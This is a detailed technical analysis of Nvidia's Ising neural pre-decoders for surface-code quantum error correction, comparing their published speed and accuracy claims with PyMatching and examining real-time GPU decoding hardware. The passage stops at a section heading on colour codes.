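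During training, the software starts each noise model from a base error rate between 0.001 and 0.01, then varies that rate at random for different kinds of fault. Chamberland and colleagues trained the network at distances 21 and 31 and tested it on simulated syndromes at several distances. With uncorrelated PyMatching, the learned weights gave an only slightly higher logical error rate than weights from the true noise model. With correlated PyMatching, the learned weights sometimes gave a lower rate than the true ones, because small errors in the first pass's probabilities can happen to improve the second pass.

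The team also applied the noise-learning network to the syndromes that remain after Model 5, but the logical error rate was slightly higher. An improvement had seemed reasonable to expect because the pre-decoder changes the statistics on which PyMatching's weights are based. However, better weights can't fix the long strings of errors that cause most of the remaining failures. These results don't support the paper's earlier claim that noise learning can further reduce the pipeline's logical error rate.

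The tests used simulated noise in which every gate of a given kind has the same error probabilities. The 25 numbers can't describe a patch with one unusually bad qubit, or errors that spread between qubits that aren't sharing a gate.

### Which noise the released weights use

Nvidia describes the noise that the released weights are meant for in several ways. On a developer page, it says they are for SI1000 noise, a model of superconducting processors in which measurements fail five times as often as two-qubit gates. On its product page, it mentions only its "depolarizing noise model". According to the model card, the noise must be consistent with a "25-parameter training distribution", which could suggest that the training covered many different noise models.

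Nvidia states in the Ising Decoding repository that the released weights are for uniform circuit-level depolarizing noise, and that people who train their own can use other 25-parameter noise models. This matches the paper and is probably correct. Under uniform noise, measurements fail two thirds as often as two-qubit gates, so the released weights may not suit a laboratory's superconducting processor.

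Quantum Computing Report's *Evaluating Neural Pre-Decoding with NVIDIA Ising* describes an outside test with a 1.66-fold reduction in logical errors at distance 9, and credits the network's ability to learn hardware-specific noise. Chamberland and colleagues obtained the same factor for the Accurate model at distance 9 and p = 0.006 with uniform simulated noise. A gain of that size therefore doesn't depend on hardware-specific patterns, and the outside test doesn't show that the network learned them.

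### What a laboratory can retrain

To train a new surface-code network, a laboratory sets the 25 probabilities, picks one of four orientations for the patch and selects one of the five models. It can also run the decoder on its own recorded detection events, after the software checks that they match the chosen circuit and noise model. These records don't show which errors occurred, so the laboratory can't train on them directly. It has to estimate its noise and simulate it to produce training examples. Nvidia points out that a laboratory can do all this without sharing its data.

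Users can go beyond these settings by changing the code. According to Quantum Computing Report, an outside group called EdenCode connected the training framework to its own simulator and applied it to repetition codes. EdenCode tested six networks with 50,000 to 7.1 million parameters, on both simple noise and noise with correlated errors from faulty CNOTs.

The training code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. The two surface-code networks have the NVIDIA Open Model License, which also permits commercial use. Users have to sign in to the model-sharing site Hugging Face to download them. The colour-code network that Nvidia released in July 2026 has the OpenMDW-1.1 licence, according to Nvidia's *Ising-Decoder-ColorCode-1-Fast Overview* (2026).

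## Where the figures of 2.5 times faster and 3 times more accurate come from

In its press release, Nvidia describes the Ising decoding models as "up to 2.5x faster and 3x more accurate than pyMatching". The release doesn't include the model, code distance or physical error rate behind these figures, but Nvidia gives them in its technical post. The 2.5x figure comes from the Fast model on a distance-13 patch, and the 3x figure comes from the Accurate model on a distance-31 patch.

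The speed-up is the time PyMatching takes on its own divided by the time the network and PyMatching take together. The accuracy figure is the accuracy gain used in the earlier tables, a ratio of logical error rates, so "3 times more accurate" means a third as many logical errors.

In the repository's 104-round example, PyMatching alone fails in 30 of 10,000 runs. A decoder with a gain of 3 would fail in 10, which would raise the share of correct runs only from 99.7% to 99.9%. The ratio of the failure rates is more useful than that difference because a long computation needs its logical qubits to survive a huge number of rounds.

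### The conditions behind each figure

At d = 13 and p = 0.003, the Fast model and PyMatching together are 2.5 times faster than PyMatching alone, but they make only about 10% fewer logical errors, an accuracy gain of 1.11. At the same setting, the Accurate model is 2.25 times faster and makes 35% fewer logical errors, a gain of 1.53. Both results come from simulated runs of 104 rounds.

The threefold gain in accuracy is for the Accurate model at d = 31 and p = 0.003. The technical post gives no speed-up for this case, but Nvidia's paper on the networks reports 1.97 times. So neither model reaches both headline figures at either of the settings those figures come from.

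The Accurate model beats both figures at once at d = 31 and p = 0.006, where it is 3.42 times faster than PyMatching and 3.21 times more accurate. Nvidia could have advertised these numbers, but they are less relevant to a useful quantum computer, because 0.006 is so close to the threshold that the patches would have to be enormous.

In the Fast model's card, Nvidia claims a reduction in logical errors of "at least 2x", rising to 4x at distance 31. But in the paper's results at p = 0.003 and p = 0.006, the model's gain never exceeds 1.44. The card's figures are closer to those of Model 5, which has eight times as many parameters and a gain of 3.89 at distance 31 and p = 0.003. Nvidia hasn't released trained weights for Model 5, so the card may describe the wrong network. A later copy of the card cites the paper but repeats the claims.

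### Results for single blocks

The paper's timings are for one block at a time, with as many rounds as the code distance. The table compares them with the 104-round results. All values are relative to uncorrelated PyMatching alone, and asterisks mark values Nvidia extrapolated.

| Distance | Rounds | p | Fast: speed-up | Fast: accuracy gain | Accurate: speed-up | Accurate: accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
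| 13 | 104 | 0.003 | 2.5 | 1.11 | 2.25 | 1.53 |
| 13 | 13 | 0.003 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| 13 | 13 | 0.006 | 1.83 | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.76 |
| 21 | 21 | 0.003 | 1.88 | 0.70 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 21 | 21 | 0.006 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 2.28 |
| 31 | 31 | 0.003 | 1.98 | 1.37* | 1.97 | 3.02* |
| 31 | 31 | 0.006 | 2.75 | 1.44 | 3.42 | 3.21 |

The first two rows have the same distance and error rate, but the Fast model improves both speed and accuracy in 104-round runs and makes both worse in a 13-round block.

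The largest speed-up in the table is 3.42, at d = 31 and p = 0.006. PyMatching alone takes 91.06 microseconds per round. The Accurate model takes 3.77 microseconds, and PyMatching then takes 22.86 to decode the residual syndrome, for a total of 26.63. Dividing 91.06 by 26.63 gives 3.42.

In the same test, the Fast model takes 2.61 microseconds, 1.17 microseconds less than the Accurate model. But it leaves more detection events, which PyMatching needs 30.45 microseconds to process, so decoding with the Accurate model is faster overall. At p = 0.003, the Accurate model's extra running time almost cancels out the matching time it saves, and the two models have practically the same speed-up.

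A faster network can increase the speed-up only up to a limit, because PyMatching still has to run. If the Accurate model took no time, the speed-up at d = 31 and p = 0.006 would be 4.0. For the Fast model in a 13-round block at p = 0.003, the limit is 2.56, barely above the headline figure of 2.5.

Nvidia's researchers argue that the results at large distances matter most. They expect early fault-tolerant computers to have fairly high physical error rates and so to need distances of at least 21. This argument is reasonable for speed, since both models are faster than PyMatching at distances 21 and 31. It is less convincing for the accuracy of the Fast model, which has a gain of 0.70 at distance 21 and p = 0.003.

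### The extrapolated threefold gain

Nvidia marks the figure of 3.02 behind the "3x" claim as extrapolated. Logical errors at d = 31 and p = 0.003 are so rare that the researchers simulated d = 31 only near the threshold. They don't describe how they extended the results to lower error rates.

The extrapolated values don't fit the simulated ones well. At p = 0.003, the Accurate model's gain stays between 1.17 and 1.32 from distance 13 to distance 21, then jumps to 3.02 at distance 31. The Fast model's gain falls steadily to 0.70 at distance 21, then rises to 1.37 at distance 31. The extrapolated gains are much closer to the ones Nvidia simulated at distance 31 and p = 0.006, which are 3.21 and 1.44.

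This pattern suggests that the extrapolation assumes the gain hardly changes as p falls. But at distance 21, halving p from 0.006 to 0.003 cuts the Accurate model's gain from 2.28 to 1.31. If gains fell by the same proportion at distance 31, the Accurate model's would be about 1.8 instead of 3, and the Fast model would make more errors than PyMatching alone.

More simulation could settle the question. The formula gives PyMatching a logical error rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at d = 31 and p = 0.003, so seeing 100 failures would take roughly 3 billion blocks. If the threefold gain is real, it would take about three times as many with the Accurate model. At Nvidia's measured speeds, the matching for both tests would take about 70 days on one processor core. Blocks are independent, so a cluster could do it in a day or two.

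Until someone runs that test, the best evidence for a threefold gain is the simulated result at p = 0.006.

### Why the 104-round test gives a larger speed-up

Nvidia's *CUDA-Q QEC 0.6 Enables Real-Time QEC with NVQLink*, a post about the software that runs the decoders, gives the times behind the figure of 2.5 times faster. In 104-round runs, the Fast model and PyMatching together take 2.1 microseconds per round, and the Accurate model and PyMatching together take 2.3. The post doesn't state the time for PyMatching alone as a number, but 2.1 × 2.5 gives 5.25 microseconds per round. Nvidia reports a similar time in the repository's example, 543.9 microseconds per run, or 5.23 per round.

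In the paper's 13-round block, PyMatching alone takes 3.38 microseconds per round at the same distance and error rate, so the longer run makes the baseline about 55% slower per round. The longer run also cuts the pipeline's time from 3.72 to 2.1 microseconds per round. These two changes multiply the speed-up by 1.55 and 1.77, raising it from 0.91 to 2.5. Against a baseline of 3.38 microseconds, the pipeline at 2.1 microseconds would be only 1.6 times faster.

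Nvidia doesn't explain why PyMatching slows down. One possible cause is the size of the matching graph, which grows from 2,184 detectors for 13 rounds to 17,472 for 104. A larger graph is less likely to fit in the processor's fastest memory.

The pipeline's improvement is easier to trace. Nvidia's *AI Predecoder with CUDA-Q Realtime*, a guide to running the benchmark, includes sample output with an average time of 215.5 microseconds per run. This is 2.07 microseconds per round, so the output probably comes from the Fast model. PyMatching takes 75.6 microseconds of the total. The network and the software around it take the other 139.9 microseconds, or 1.35 per round. In the 13-round block, the network alone takes 2.40 microseconds per round.

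A small block uses only part of a large GPU's capacity. According to the paper, two 13-round blocks processed together take no longer than one. A distance-21 block has 4.2 times as many positions as a distance-13 block, but the Fast model's total time rises by only 26%, from 31 to 39 microseconds. A 104-round run has eight times as many positions as a 13-round block, so it uses the GPU much more efficiently.

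The residual matching also takes less time per round, 0.73 microseconds instead of 1.32. In the sample output, the network cuts the average number of detection events per run by 98.3%, from 931 to 16. With so few events left, much of PyMatching's remaining time is probably fixed overhead for each call, which a longer run spreads over more rounds.

Two other differences between the tests put the 104-round result at a disadvantage. The paper times the network using 8-bit numbers (FP8), while the 104-round test uses 16-bit numbers (FP16), which are usually slower. The paper's network timings also leave out data transfers between the CPU and GPU, to isolate the network's steady running time, whereas the 104-round test times each run from when the software submits it to when the answer comes back. Lower precision and a narrower definition of running time therefore don't explain the larger speed-up.

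Both tests used essentially the same hardware. Nvidia calls the GPU a B300 in one post and a GB300 in the other post and the paper, but the GB300 combines B300 GPUs with Grace CPUs, and PyMatching runs on a Grace CPU in both tests. Nvidia also says that the 104-round test used "8 batches", which probably refers to the eight copies of the network in the benchmark's settings. The copies shouldn't affect the sample timing much, because a new run arrives every 2,000 microseconds in that example and the software nearly always finishes one run before the next begins.

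The Fast model takes less time per round on a longer block, but a gate has to wait for the whole block to be decoded. The answer arrives about 48 microseconds after the end of a 13-round block and 215 microseconds after the end of a 104-round run, compared with 44 and 544 microseconds for PyMatching alone. The Fast model is therefore 2.5 times faster when 104 rounds are decoded at once, but at this error rate it would not speed up a computer that needs an answer every 13 rounds.

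### Unexplained differences in accuracy

The length of the run accounts for much of the difference in speed, but it's less clear why accuracy also differs. From the 13-round test to the 104-round test, the Fast model's accuracy gain rises from 0.91 to 1.11 and the Accurate model's from 1.32 to 1.53. Of these two tests, the Fast model improves accuracy only in the longer one. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference in accuracy in the paper, the model card or the repository.

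The released weights could be better than the ones in the paper. The card lists the Fast model as version 0.1.0, with a slightly different number of training examples from the paper. But a small test in the repository suggests that the released weights perform much as the paper describes. On a distance-7 patch with seven rounds, apparently at p = 0.003, the Fast model lowers the average logical error rate from 0.002678 to 0.002285, a factor of 1.17. This falls between the paper's factors of 1.43 at distance 5 and 1.10 at distance 9.

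The paper's timings use FP8, and if the researchers also measured accuracy in FP8, rounding could have caused some of the extra mistakes. The number of rounds could also matter. In a 13-round block, most of the Fast model's outputs are so close to the first or last round that part of their receptive field lies outside the block. In a 104-round run, 96 of the rounds are far enough from both ends to avoid this. It is hard to predict whether this helps, because the network trained on nine-round blocks, where nearly every output is close to an end.

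Running the released weights on both block lengths at both precisions would show which explanation is right. The sample outputs in Nvidia's documentation are too small to settle it. The benchmark guide reports a logical error rate of 0.0018 per run for the pipeline, against 0.0030 for PyMatching alone in the repository's example, which would make the pipeline 1.67 times more accurate. But if both rates come from sets of 10,000 runs, they represent only about 18 and 30 failures, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.

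### How fair the comparison is

The pipeline uses a GPU and a CPU, while the baseline uses only a CPU. This is a fair comparison for a laboratory that wants one answer sooner and is willing to buy a GPU, because PyMatching decodes each block on a single core and extra cores wouldn't speed it up. It is less fair as a comparison of throughput, because a Grace CPU has 72 cores that can decode different runs at the same time. Three cores could together finish a 104-round run every 181 microseconds on average, slightly more often than a pipeline that handles one run at a time, though each answer would still take 544 microseconds. Nvidia's comparisons don't account for cost or power use.

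A GPU can also process several blocks together, and Nvidia's researchers use this to argue that the pipeline needs less hardware. They consider a version of the Fast model with the quicker ReLU function at d = 13 and p = 0.006. They calculate that with two blocks at a time, the pipeline needs 3.2 times fewer parallel decoders than PyMatching alone and is still almost twice as fast on each block. With four blocks, it needs 3.56 times fewer decoders but is no longer faster. With 64, it needs 12.49 times fewer, but each block takes five times as long as with PyMatching alone.

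These savings appear to count one GPU as equal to one CPU core. They also seem to leave out the CPU cores needed for the second stage, since a GPU that processes 64 blocks produces 64 residual syndromes for PyMatching to decode. The calculation is useful for estimating how many GPUs a large machine would need, but not for comparing the total cost of the two approaches.

All the tests use simulated noise. According to Nvidia's model card, the test data have the same distribution as the training data, which normally favours a neural network. But PyMatching has a similar advantage, because it calculates its weights from the exact noise model used in the simulation. At p = 0.003 its advantage may be the larger one, since the networks were trained at p = 0.006. On a real processor, neither decoder would have an exact noise model, and Nvidia's results don't show which one's performance would fall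 more.

The tests also cover only stored qubits. They don't include lattice surgery, where merged patches have different shapes and boundaries from the ones tested. A smaller gap is that the paper's accuracy figures are only for experiments in the X basis, which detect logical phase flips. Results for logical bit flips should be similar, because the surface code is almost symmetric between the two under this noise model.

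The choice of baseline matters more. Nvidia justifies the comparison with PyMatching by calling it "the current open source industry standard", but the headline figures are relative to PyMatching's uncorrelated mode. In its repository, Nvidia calls the correlated mode the "best classical baseline". Uncorrelated matching is a sensible baseline for speed, because it is the faster mode and the one the pipeline uses for its second stage. It is easier to beat on accuracy, however, so the claim of "3x more accurate than pyMatching" is incomplete without the word "uncorrelated".

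Outside evidence gives some support for the accuracy gain, but little for the overall speed-up. In the distance-9 test that Quantum Computing Report describes, the Picasso Lab at the University of California San Diego found a speed-up of up to 2.12 times alongside the 1.66-fold reduction in logical errors. That speed-up covers only PyMatching's running time after the network has removed most of the detection events. It doesn't include the time the network takes, so it can't confirm the figure of 2.5 times.

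Nvidia's training software reports the same narrower measure. For the distance-7 example, it gives a "PyMatching speedup" of 1.8, with a warning not to treat the figure as a benchmark.

### When the pipeline wins

For single blocks, the pipeline is faster than uncorrelated PyMatching at distances 21 and 31 at both error rates Nvidia timed. At distance 13, it is slower at p = 0.003 and faster at p = 0.006. Interpolating between the two rates gives a break-even point of about p = 0.0032 for the Fast model and 0.0036 for the Accurate model. With 104 rounds in a block, both models are much faster than PyMatching at p = 0.003.

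The Accurate model makes fewer logical errors than uncorrelated PyMatching in all of the paper's tabulated results, by a factor of at least 1.17. The Fast model does so at every distance only when the error rate p is above about 0.004. Below that, it can be faster than PyMatching but less accurate, as at distance 21 and p = 0.003. The Accurate model is therefore generally the better choice for a laboratory with an error rate near 0.003, since it is only slightly slower than the Fast model at distance 21 and almost as fast at distance 31.

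Both networks can help on Google's superconducting processor, which has an effective p of about 0.004 in Nvidia's formula, once patches are large enough. The case for them is much weaker at p = 0.001. Nvidia gives no timings against uncorrelated PyMatching at that rate, but Higgott and Gidney measured 0.62 microseconds per round for PyMatching at distance 17, on a different processor. If its running time grows in proportion to the number of stabilizers, PyMatching would take about 1.3 microseconds per round at distance 25, the size the formula requires for one logical error in a trillion. The Fast network alone takes 1.87 microseconds per round at distance 21 and 2.61 at distance 31. For a single block at that error rate, the pipeline would probably be slower than PyMatching alone, even if PyMatching took no time after the network ran.

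## Running the decoder on GPUs in real time

Nvidia's timings for the Ising decoders start when the syndrome is already in the computer's memory. In a working machine, the syndrome first has to travel from the quantum processor's control electronics to the GPU, and the answer has to get back before the next gate that depends on it. Nvidia calls its hardware design for this connection NVQLink, and the software that runs on it cudaq-realtime.

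### From the control electronics to the GPU

The syndrome's path to the GPU starts at an FPGA, a configurable chip in the quantum computer's controller. Controllers use FPGAs to generate the pulses that drive the qubits and to turn the returning signals into measurement results. The FPGA packs the syndrome into network packets and sends them over Ethernet to a network card in the GPU's server.

Caldwell and colleagues also considered plugging the controller directly into the server as an expansion card. They rejected this because servers have few expansion slots, while a large quantum computer has many control units. With Ethernet, a builder can add more units through ordinary network switches, and the cable and packet handling add only nanoseconds of delay.

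In most servers, the CPU and operating system handle incoming packets, which causes unpredictable delays. NVQLink avoids this with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets the network card write data straight into the GPU's memory.

The connection doesn't resend lost packets, because waiting for a second copy would delay the packets behind it. Caldwell and colleagues consider losses extremely unlikely, since Nvidia designs its cables for an error rate below one bit in 10¹⁵. That limit is less reassuring when the target is one logical error in a trillion. In Nvidia's own tests, the FPGA sends one byte per detector, or 1,344 bits per round for a distance-13 patch. At the rated limit, about one round in 740 billion would contain a wrong bit. Real cables may have far fewer errors, and a lost packet doesn't have to cause a logical error. The builder can also number the packets so that software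 can detect a loss, or send each packet twice, as Caldwell and colleagues suggest.

### Launching the network and returning the answer

The data arrive in a ring buffer, a fixed set of memory slots that the sender fills in rotation. Each slot has a flag that changes when new data come in. A program called the dispatcher watches the flags and starts the right decoder.

According to Nvidia's *Introducing cudaq-realtime for programming the Logical QPU*, the dispatcher can run continuously on the GPU without involving the CPU. The Ising pipeline instead uses a version that runs on the CPU. When a syndrome arrives, this dispatcher launches a CUDA graph, a recording of all the GPU operations that the network needs. Without the recording, the CPU would launch the operations one by one, which could take a large share of the time for a network that finishes in tens of microseconds.

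The operations in the graph come from TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks quickly. A laboratory exports its network to ONNX, a standard file format, and TensorRT compiles it for a particular GPU. Compiling takes a minute or two, and later runs reuse the result. For 104 rounds at distance 13, each copy of the compiled network needs about 11 megabytes of GPU memory.

One of several PyMatching processes on the CPU then decodes the residual syndrome. The combined answer goes into a reply slot in the ring buffer, and the network card sends it back to the FPGA.

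The quantum processor can keep working while the decoder runs. In Nvidia's programming interface, one instruction sends a syndrome and another retrieves the correction. The program has to wait only at the second instruction, which it can delay until a gate depends on the correction.

### The network round trip

Caldwell and colleagues measured the round-trip time between an FPGA and a GPU. The FPGA sent a 32-byte packet containing the current time, a program on the GPU sent it straight back, and the FPGA compared that time with the time the packet returned. Nvidia reports a mean of 3.84 microseconds and a maximum of 3.96 over 1,000 packets. These figures exclude a short warm-up period with longer delays. The test did not include a quantum processor, decoder or dispatcher.

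Nvidia has since repeated the test with newer software and on a larger server, and added a dispatcher that runs on the GPU. The times are in microseconds.

| Hardware | What the test included | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 GPU, October 2025 | Network only | 3.84 | 3.96 |
| RTX PRO 6000 GPU, newer software | Network only | 2.92 | 4.43 |
| RTX PRO 6000 GPU, newer software | Network and dispatcher | 3.76 | 4.28 |
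| GB200 server | Network only | 5.31 | 7.22 |
| GB200 server | Network and dispatcher | 6.53 | 7.56 |
| GB200 server | Network and a more flexible dispatcher | 8.23 | 9.69 |

The GB200 results are the most relevant to Ising because Nvidia has tested the Ising pipeline with an FPGA on that server. However, they don't include the CPU-based dispatcher that Ising uses. Ising's messages would also be much larger than 32 bytes. A 104-round run at distance 13 takes 17,536 bytes, which would add about 1.4 microseconds at 100 gigabits per second.

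Even a 10-microsecond round trip would add only about 5% to the time for a 104-round run, but it would add about 20% to the 48 microseconds that the Fast model and PyMatching need for a 13-round block at p = 0.003.

Quantum Computing Report's *Alice & Bob Proposes Decoupled AI Topologies* describes a link delay of a few microseconds as too long for decoding a superconducting processor cycle by cycle. The delay adds latency but doesn't reduce throughput, because the FPGA can send new rounds while earlier ones are still in transit.

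### Keeping up with one-microsecond rounds

The Fast model averages 2.1 microseconds per round over 104 rounds, so the whole run takes about 218 microseconds. The Accurate model takes 2.3 microseconds per round, or about 239 microseconds in total. A superconducting processor with one-microsecond rounds measures those rounds in 104 microseconds. If the pipeline handles one run at a time, it falls behind by a factor of more than two, and the backlog grows exponentially.

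This calculation doesn't seem to include the "8 batches" that Nvidia mentions, which are probably the eight copies of the network on the GPU. If Nvidia had divided by eight as well as by 104, each run would take about 1.7 milliseconds, but the sample runs in its benchmark guide average 215.5 microseconds.

The eight copies could still increase throughput, because they can work on different runs at the same time. Three runs in progress at once would be enough to keep up with one patch if they didn't slow each other down, but the copies share one GPU, so some slowdown is likely. The sample output doesn't show whether one GPU can keep up, because the benchmark submits only 500 runs per second, while a patch with one-microsecond rounds would produce about 9,600. The benchmark also has a setting that submits runs as fast as possible, which would test this.

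More copies wouldn't shorten the wait for an answer, which is far longer than the 10 microseconds that Gidney's factoring estimate allows for the whole control system to react. The wait also varies, from 155 microseconds for the fastest run in the sample to more than 363 for one run in a hundred. A gate that depends on several patches has to wait for the slowest one.

In its post, Nvidia sees times near 2 microseconds as a sign that GPUs can play a significant role in real-time decoding, including for superconducting processors. It suggests several ways to go faster, including lower-precision numbers, more GPUs and a faster second stage. Other hardware has already reached the one-microsecond target at a larger distance. The neural decoder in *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Gu, 2026) processes each round of a distance-19 surface code in under a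 microsecond on a single FPGA.

### Slower machines

Neutral-atom and trapped-ion processors take around a millisecond per round, according to *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (2025). At that pace, the Fast model and PyMatching need 0.2% of the measurement time. One GPU handling one run at a time could serve about 480 distance-13 patches.

However, a single CPU core running PyMatching alone could serve about 190. *IonQ's Real-Time Decoder Runs on a Single Laptop CPU* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that 12 laptop cores kept pace with a simulated ion-trap computer with 408 logical qubits. Speed is therefore a weak reason to use Ising on these machines.

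Faster readout wouldn't change this by much. Infleqtion's *Bringing AI-Accelerated Quantum Error Correction to Neutral-Atom Logical Qubits* cites research on a path to reading out neutral atoms in 60 microseconds. PyMatching alone needs about 5 microseconds per round at distance 13 and p = 0.003, so even if an entire round took only 60 microseconds, PyMatching would be running less than a tenth of the time.

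### Number formats and cheaper functions

Storing the network's numbers less precisely can make it run faster. The 16-bit format, FP16, keeps about three significant decimal digits. The more precise version of the 8-bit format, FP8, has only eight values from 1 to just below 2, so it rounds 1.3 to 1.25. Compared with FP16, FP8 halves the data the GPU has to move and lets it do more multiplications per second. The final corrections are yes-or-no decisions, so rounding changes the result only when it pushes a score across the threshold.

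TensorRT supports both formats, and Nvidia's *Real-Time Decoding, Algorithmic GPU Decoders, and AI Inference Enhancements* lists several others it supports. Chamberland and colleagues suggest going down to NVFP4, a 4-bit format with at most 16 different values before scaling. They expect the network would have to be trained with the rounding included to stay accurate, and leave this to future work.

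Faster arithmetic helps less with small blocks because they don't fully use the GPU. With the Fast model, the GPU performs about five times as many multiplications per second on a distance-31 block as on a distance-13 block.

Replacing GELU with ReLU, which takes less computation, also saves more time at larger distances. It shortens the Fast network's running time by 4% at distance 13, 8% at distance 21 and 18% at distance 31.

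These savings shrink once PyMatching's time is included. At distance 31 and p = 0.006, ReLU saves 0.47 of 33.1 microseconds per round, or about 1.4%, assuming PyMatching has the same amount of work to do. It also lowers the accuracy gain from 1.44 to 0.85, which means 70% more logical errors. Chamberland and colleagues consider ReLU worthwhile because a small loss of accuracy rarely requires a larger patch. But a 1.4% saving in time is hardly worth any loss of accuracy, so ReLU makes sense only with a much faster second stage.

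### Batching

A GPU can also process several blocks together, which is called batching. The blocks can come from different logical qubits or from different parts of the same computation.

In the earlier example, a batch of 64 reduces the number of parallel decoders by a factor of 12.49, even though decoding runs at a fifth of PyMatching's speed. PyMatching alone needs 8 parallel decoders per logical qubit, or 512 for 64 logical qubits. With batches of 64, each decoder is five times slower, so avoiding a backlog takes about 41 decoders instead of 8. But these 41 serve all 64 logical qubits, and 512/41 is 12.49. Chamberland and colleagues don't give the figure of 41, but the same calculation also reproduces their ratios for batches of 2 and 4.

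The 41 decoders are GPUs and the 512 are CPU cores, which eight Grace CPUs could provide. Batching greatly reduces the number of GPUs that Nvidia's pipeline needs, but PyMatching alone would probably still need less hardware in this example.

Batching also makes gates wait longer. In the earlier factoring example, waiting for PyMatching alone took about 50 hours in total. At a fifth of that speed, the waiting would take about ten days.

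### The projection for 13 GPUs

Chamberland and colleagues say that several GPUs working in parallel can bring the decoding time well below one microsecond per round. Their lowest figure, 0.11 microseconds for the Fast model on 13 GPUs at distance 13, is projected from the time one GPU takes. Nvidia's benchmark software can use only one GPU so far.

The calculation starts with 1,000 rounds that the machine has already measured. The software divides them into overlapping blocks of 39 rounds, which the GPUs process in two passes, as in the parallel-window scheme. The two passes together take about 110 microseconds, or 0.11 microseconds per round. Adding both rounds and GPUs would lower the time per round further, but the two passes would still take about 110 microseconds.

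The figure covers only the neural network, not PyMatching or the time needed to transfer results from the first pass to the second. At p = 0.003, PyMatching would add roughly 100 microseconds to the two passes, so a gate could wait more than 200 microseconds for the decoder's result, no matter how many GPUs the machine had.

Thirteen GPUs may also be too few for this calculation. Thirteen would be enough if the blocks didn't overlap and each GPU settled 78 rounds in its two passes. In the scheme described earlier, the blocks overlap and each GPU settles 52 rounds, so 1,000 rounds would need 20 GPUs.

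But a machine that only has to keep pace with its measurements wouldn't need that many. If one GPU settles 52 rounds every 110 microseconds, three GPUs can keep up with one-microsecond rounds. At p = 0.003, they would also need about two CPU cores for the remaining matching, while PyMatching alone would need about six. At p = 0.006, the three GPUs would need five cores, and PyMatching alone would need 15. These estimates are for one logical qubit without batching, and they assume that PyMatching takes as long per round on 39-round blocks as on 13-round ones.

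### Tests with control hardware

Nvidia's most realistic published test of Ising is a demonstration with an FPGA but no quantum processor. Nvidia's *AI Predecoder with CUDA-Q Realtime (with FPGA Data Injection)* explains how to load a simulated syndrome into the FPGA's memory and send it through the whole pipeline. The memory holds 32 kilobytes, which is enough for only one 104-round run at distance 13.

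In the sample output, the syndrome has 939 detection events, the network reduces them to 23, and PyMatching finds a correction for the rest. This confirms that the parts work together, but a single run is too little to judge speed. PyMatching took 211 microseconds, nearly three times its average in the software-only benchmark. That benchmark discards its first 20 runs as warm-up, so a cold start may explain much of the difference.

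### The Helios experiments

GPU decoders have run alongside a real quantum processor, but those experiments didn't use an Ising decoder. The processor, Quantinuum's trapped-ion Helios, is connected to an Nvidia Grace Hopper server, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The experiments used Bring's code, which stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. Its checks don't form the flat square grid that the Ising networks require.

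The decoder was BP+OSD, which starts with belief propagation on the GPU. If belief propagation doesn't find a set of errors that explains the syndrome, a second step called ordered-statistics decoding ranks the possible errors by probability and uses the most likely ones to solve the equations exactly. In the first experiment, Helios stored the eight logical qubits for three rounds. Decoding reduced their error rate from 4.95% to 0.925% and took a median of 67 microseconds.

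In December 2026, the same kind of decoder guided a more complex computation. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes a set of operations sufficient for any quantum algorithm. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports that the computation included seven decisions based on measurements, each with two possible outcomes, which gave 128 possible paths. At each decision, the decoder returned its result in time for Helios to choose the next operation.

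EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) gives the timings for 61,428 calls to the decoder. The median call took 1.17 milliseconds and the slowest took 34.17 milliseconds, which is less than the 40 milliseconds that Helios took to run a circuit with one layer of operations. A superconducting processor would complete more than 1,000 rounds during the median call.

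In a separate benchmark, decoding reduced the error rate per layer of logical operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. The most complex test, a Toffoli gate, used live decisions during the experiment, but the researchers did the final decoding afterward. The experiments are good evidence that a GPU can guide a computation on a slow quantum computer. They don't test Ising's accuracy or whether a GPU can meet the much tighter deadlines of superconducting processors.

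### What the adopters have reported

When Nvidia released Ising in April 2026, it named 12 organisations that were deploying the decoding models. They were five companies (EdenCode, Infleqtion, IQM, Quantum Elements and SEEQC), Sandia National Laboratories, and six universities (Cornell, Chicago, Southern California, Yonsei, UC San Diego and UC Santa Barbara). As of early December 2026, none appears to have published a result in which Ising decoded errors on a running quantum processor.

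Infleqtion, which builds neutral-atom computers, has tested the decoder in simulation. It used the released weights without retraining them and simulated a distance-9 patch 262,144 times in each of the two measurement bases. The simulation included leakage, in which an atom leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1 but the measurement still reads it as one of them. The released networks were not trained on such errors. Infleqtion says the logical error rates remained competitive and decoding was much faster. It next plans to detect which atoms have leaked or disappeared and give the network their locations, which would make decoding easier.

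IQM is working with the electronics company Zurich Instruments on a real-time demonstration that connects a 20-qubit superconducting processor to GPUs through NVQLink. A distance-3 surface code needs 17 qubits and a distance-5 code needs 49, so this processor could hold only a distance-3 patch. The demonstration would be a useful test of the connection and its timing, but Nvidia's decoders would add little to PyMatching on such a small patch.

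*NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a plan for a larger system, announced in November, that would put Nvidia GPU servers next to IBM's superconducting computers, including ones with the 120-qubit Nighthawk processor. The partners want to use it to develop and test error-correcting codes and decoders, but they haven't reported any results yet. The decoder Nvidia introduced alongside the plan was TCBP-JOBS, not Ising.

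## The version for color codes

In July 2026 Nvidia released Ising-Decoder-ColorCode-1-Fast, a decoding network for colour codes, the family of codes used to achieve the record logical error rates on Quantinuum's Helios. Nvidia reports much larger gains for this network than for its surface-code ones. At distance 31 and p = 0.003, adding it to Chromobius, an open-source colour-code decoder, makes logical errors 347.7 times rarer and decoding 7.3 times faster. The Accurate model's extrapolated gain for the surface code at the same setting was about 3.

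### How colour codes differ from the surface code

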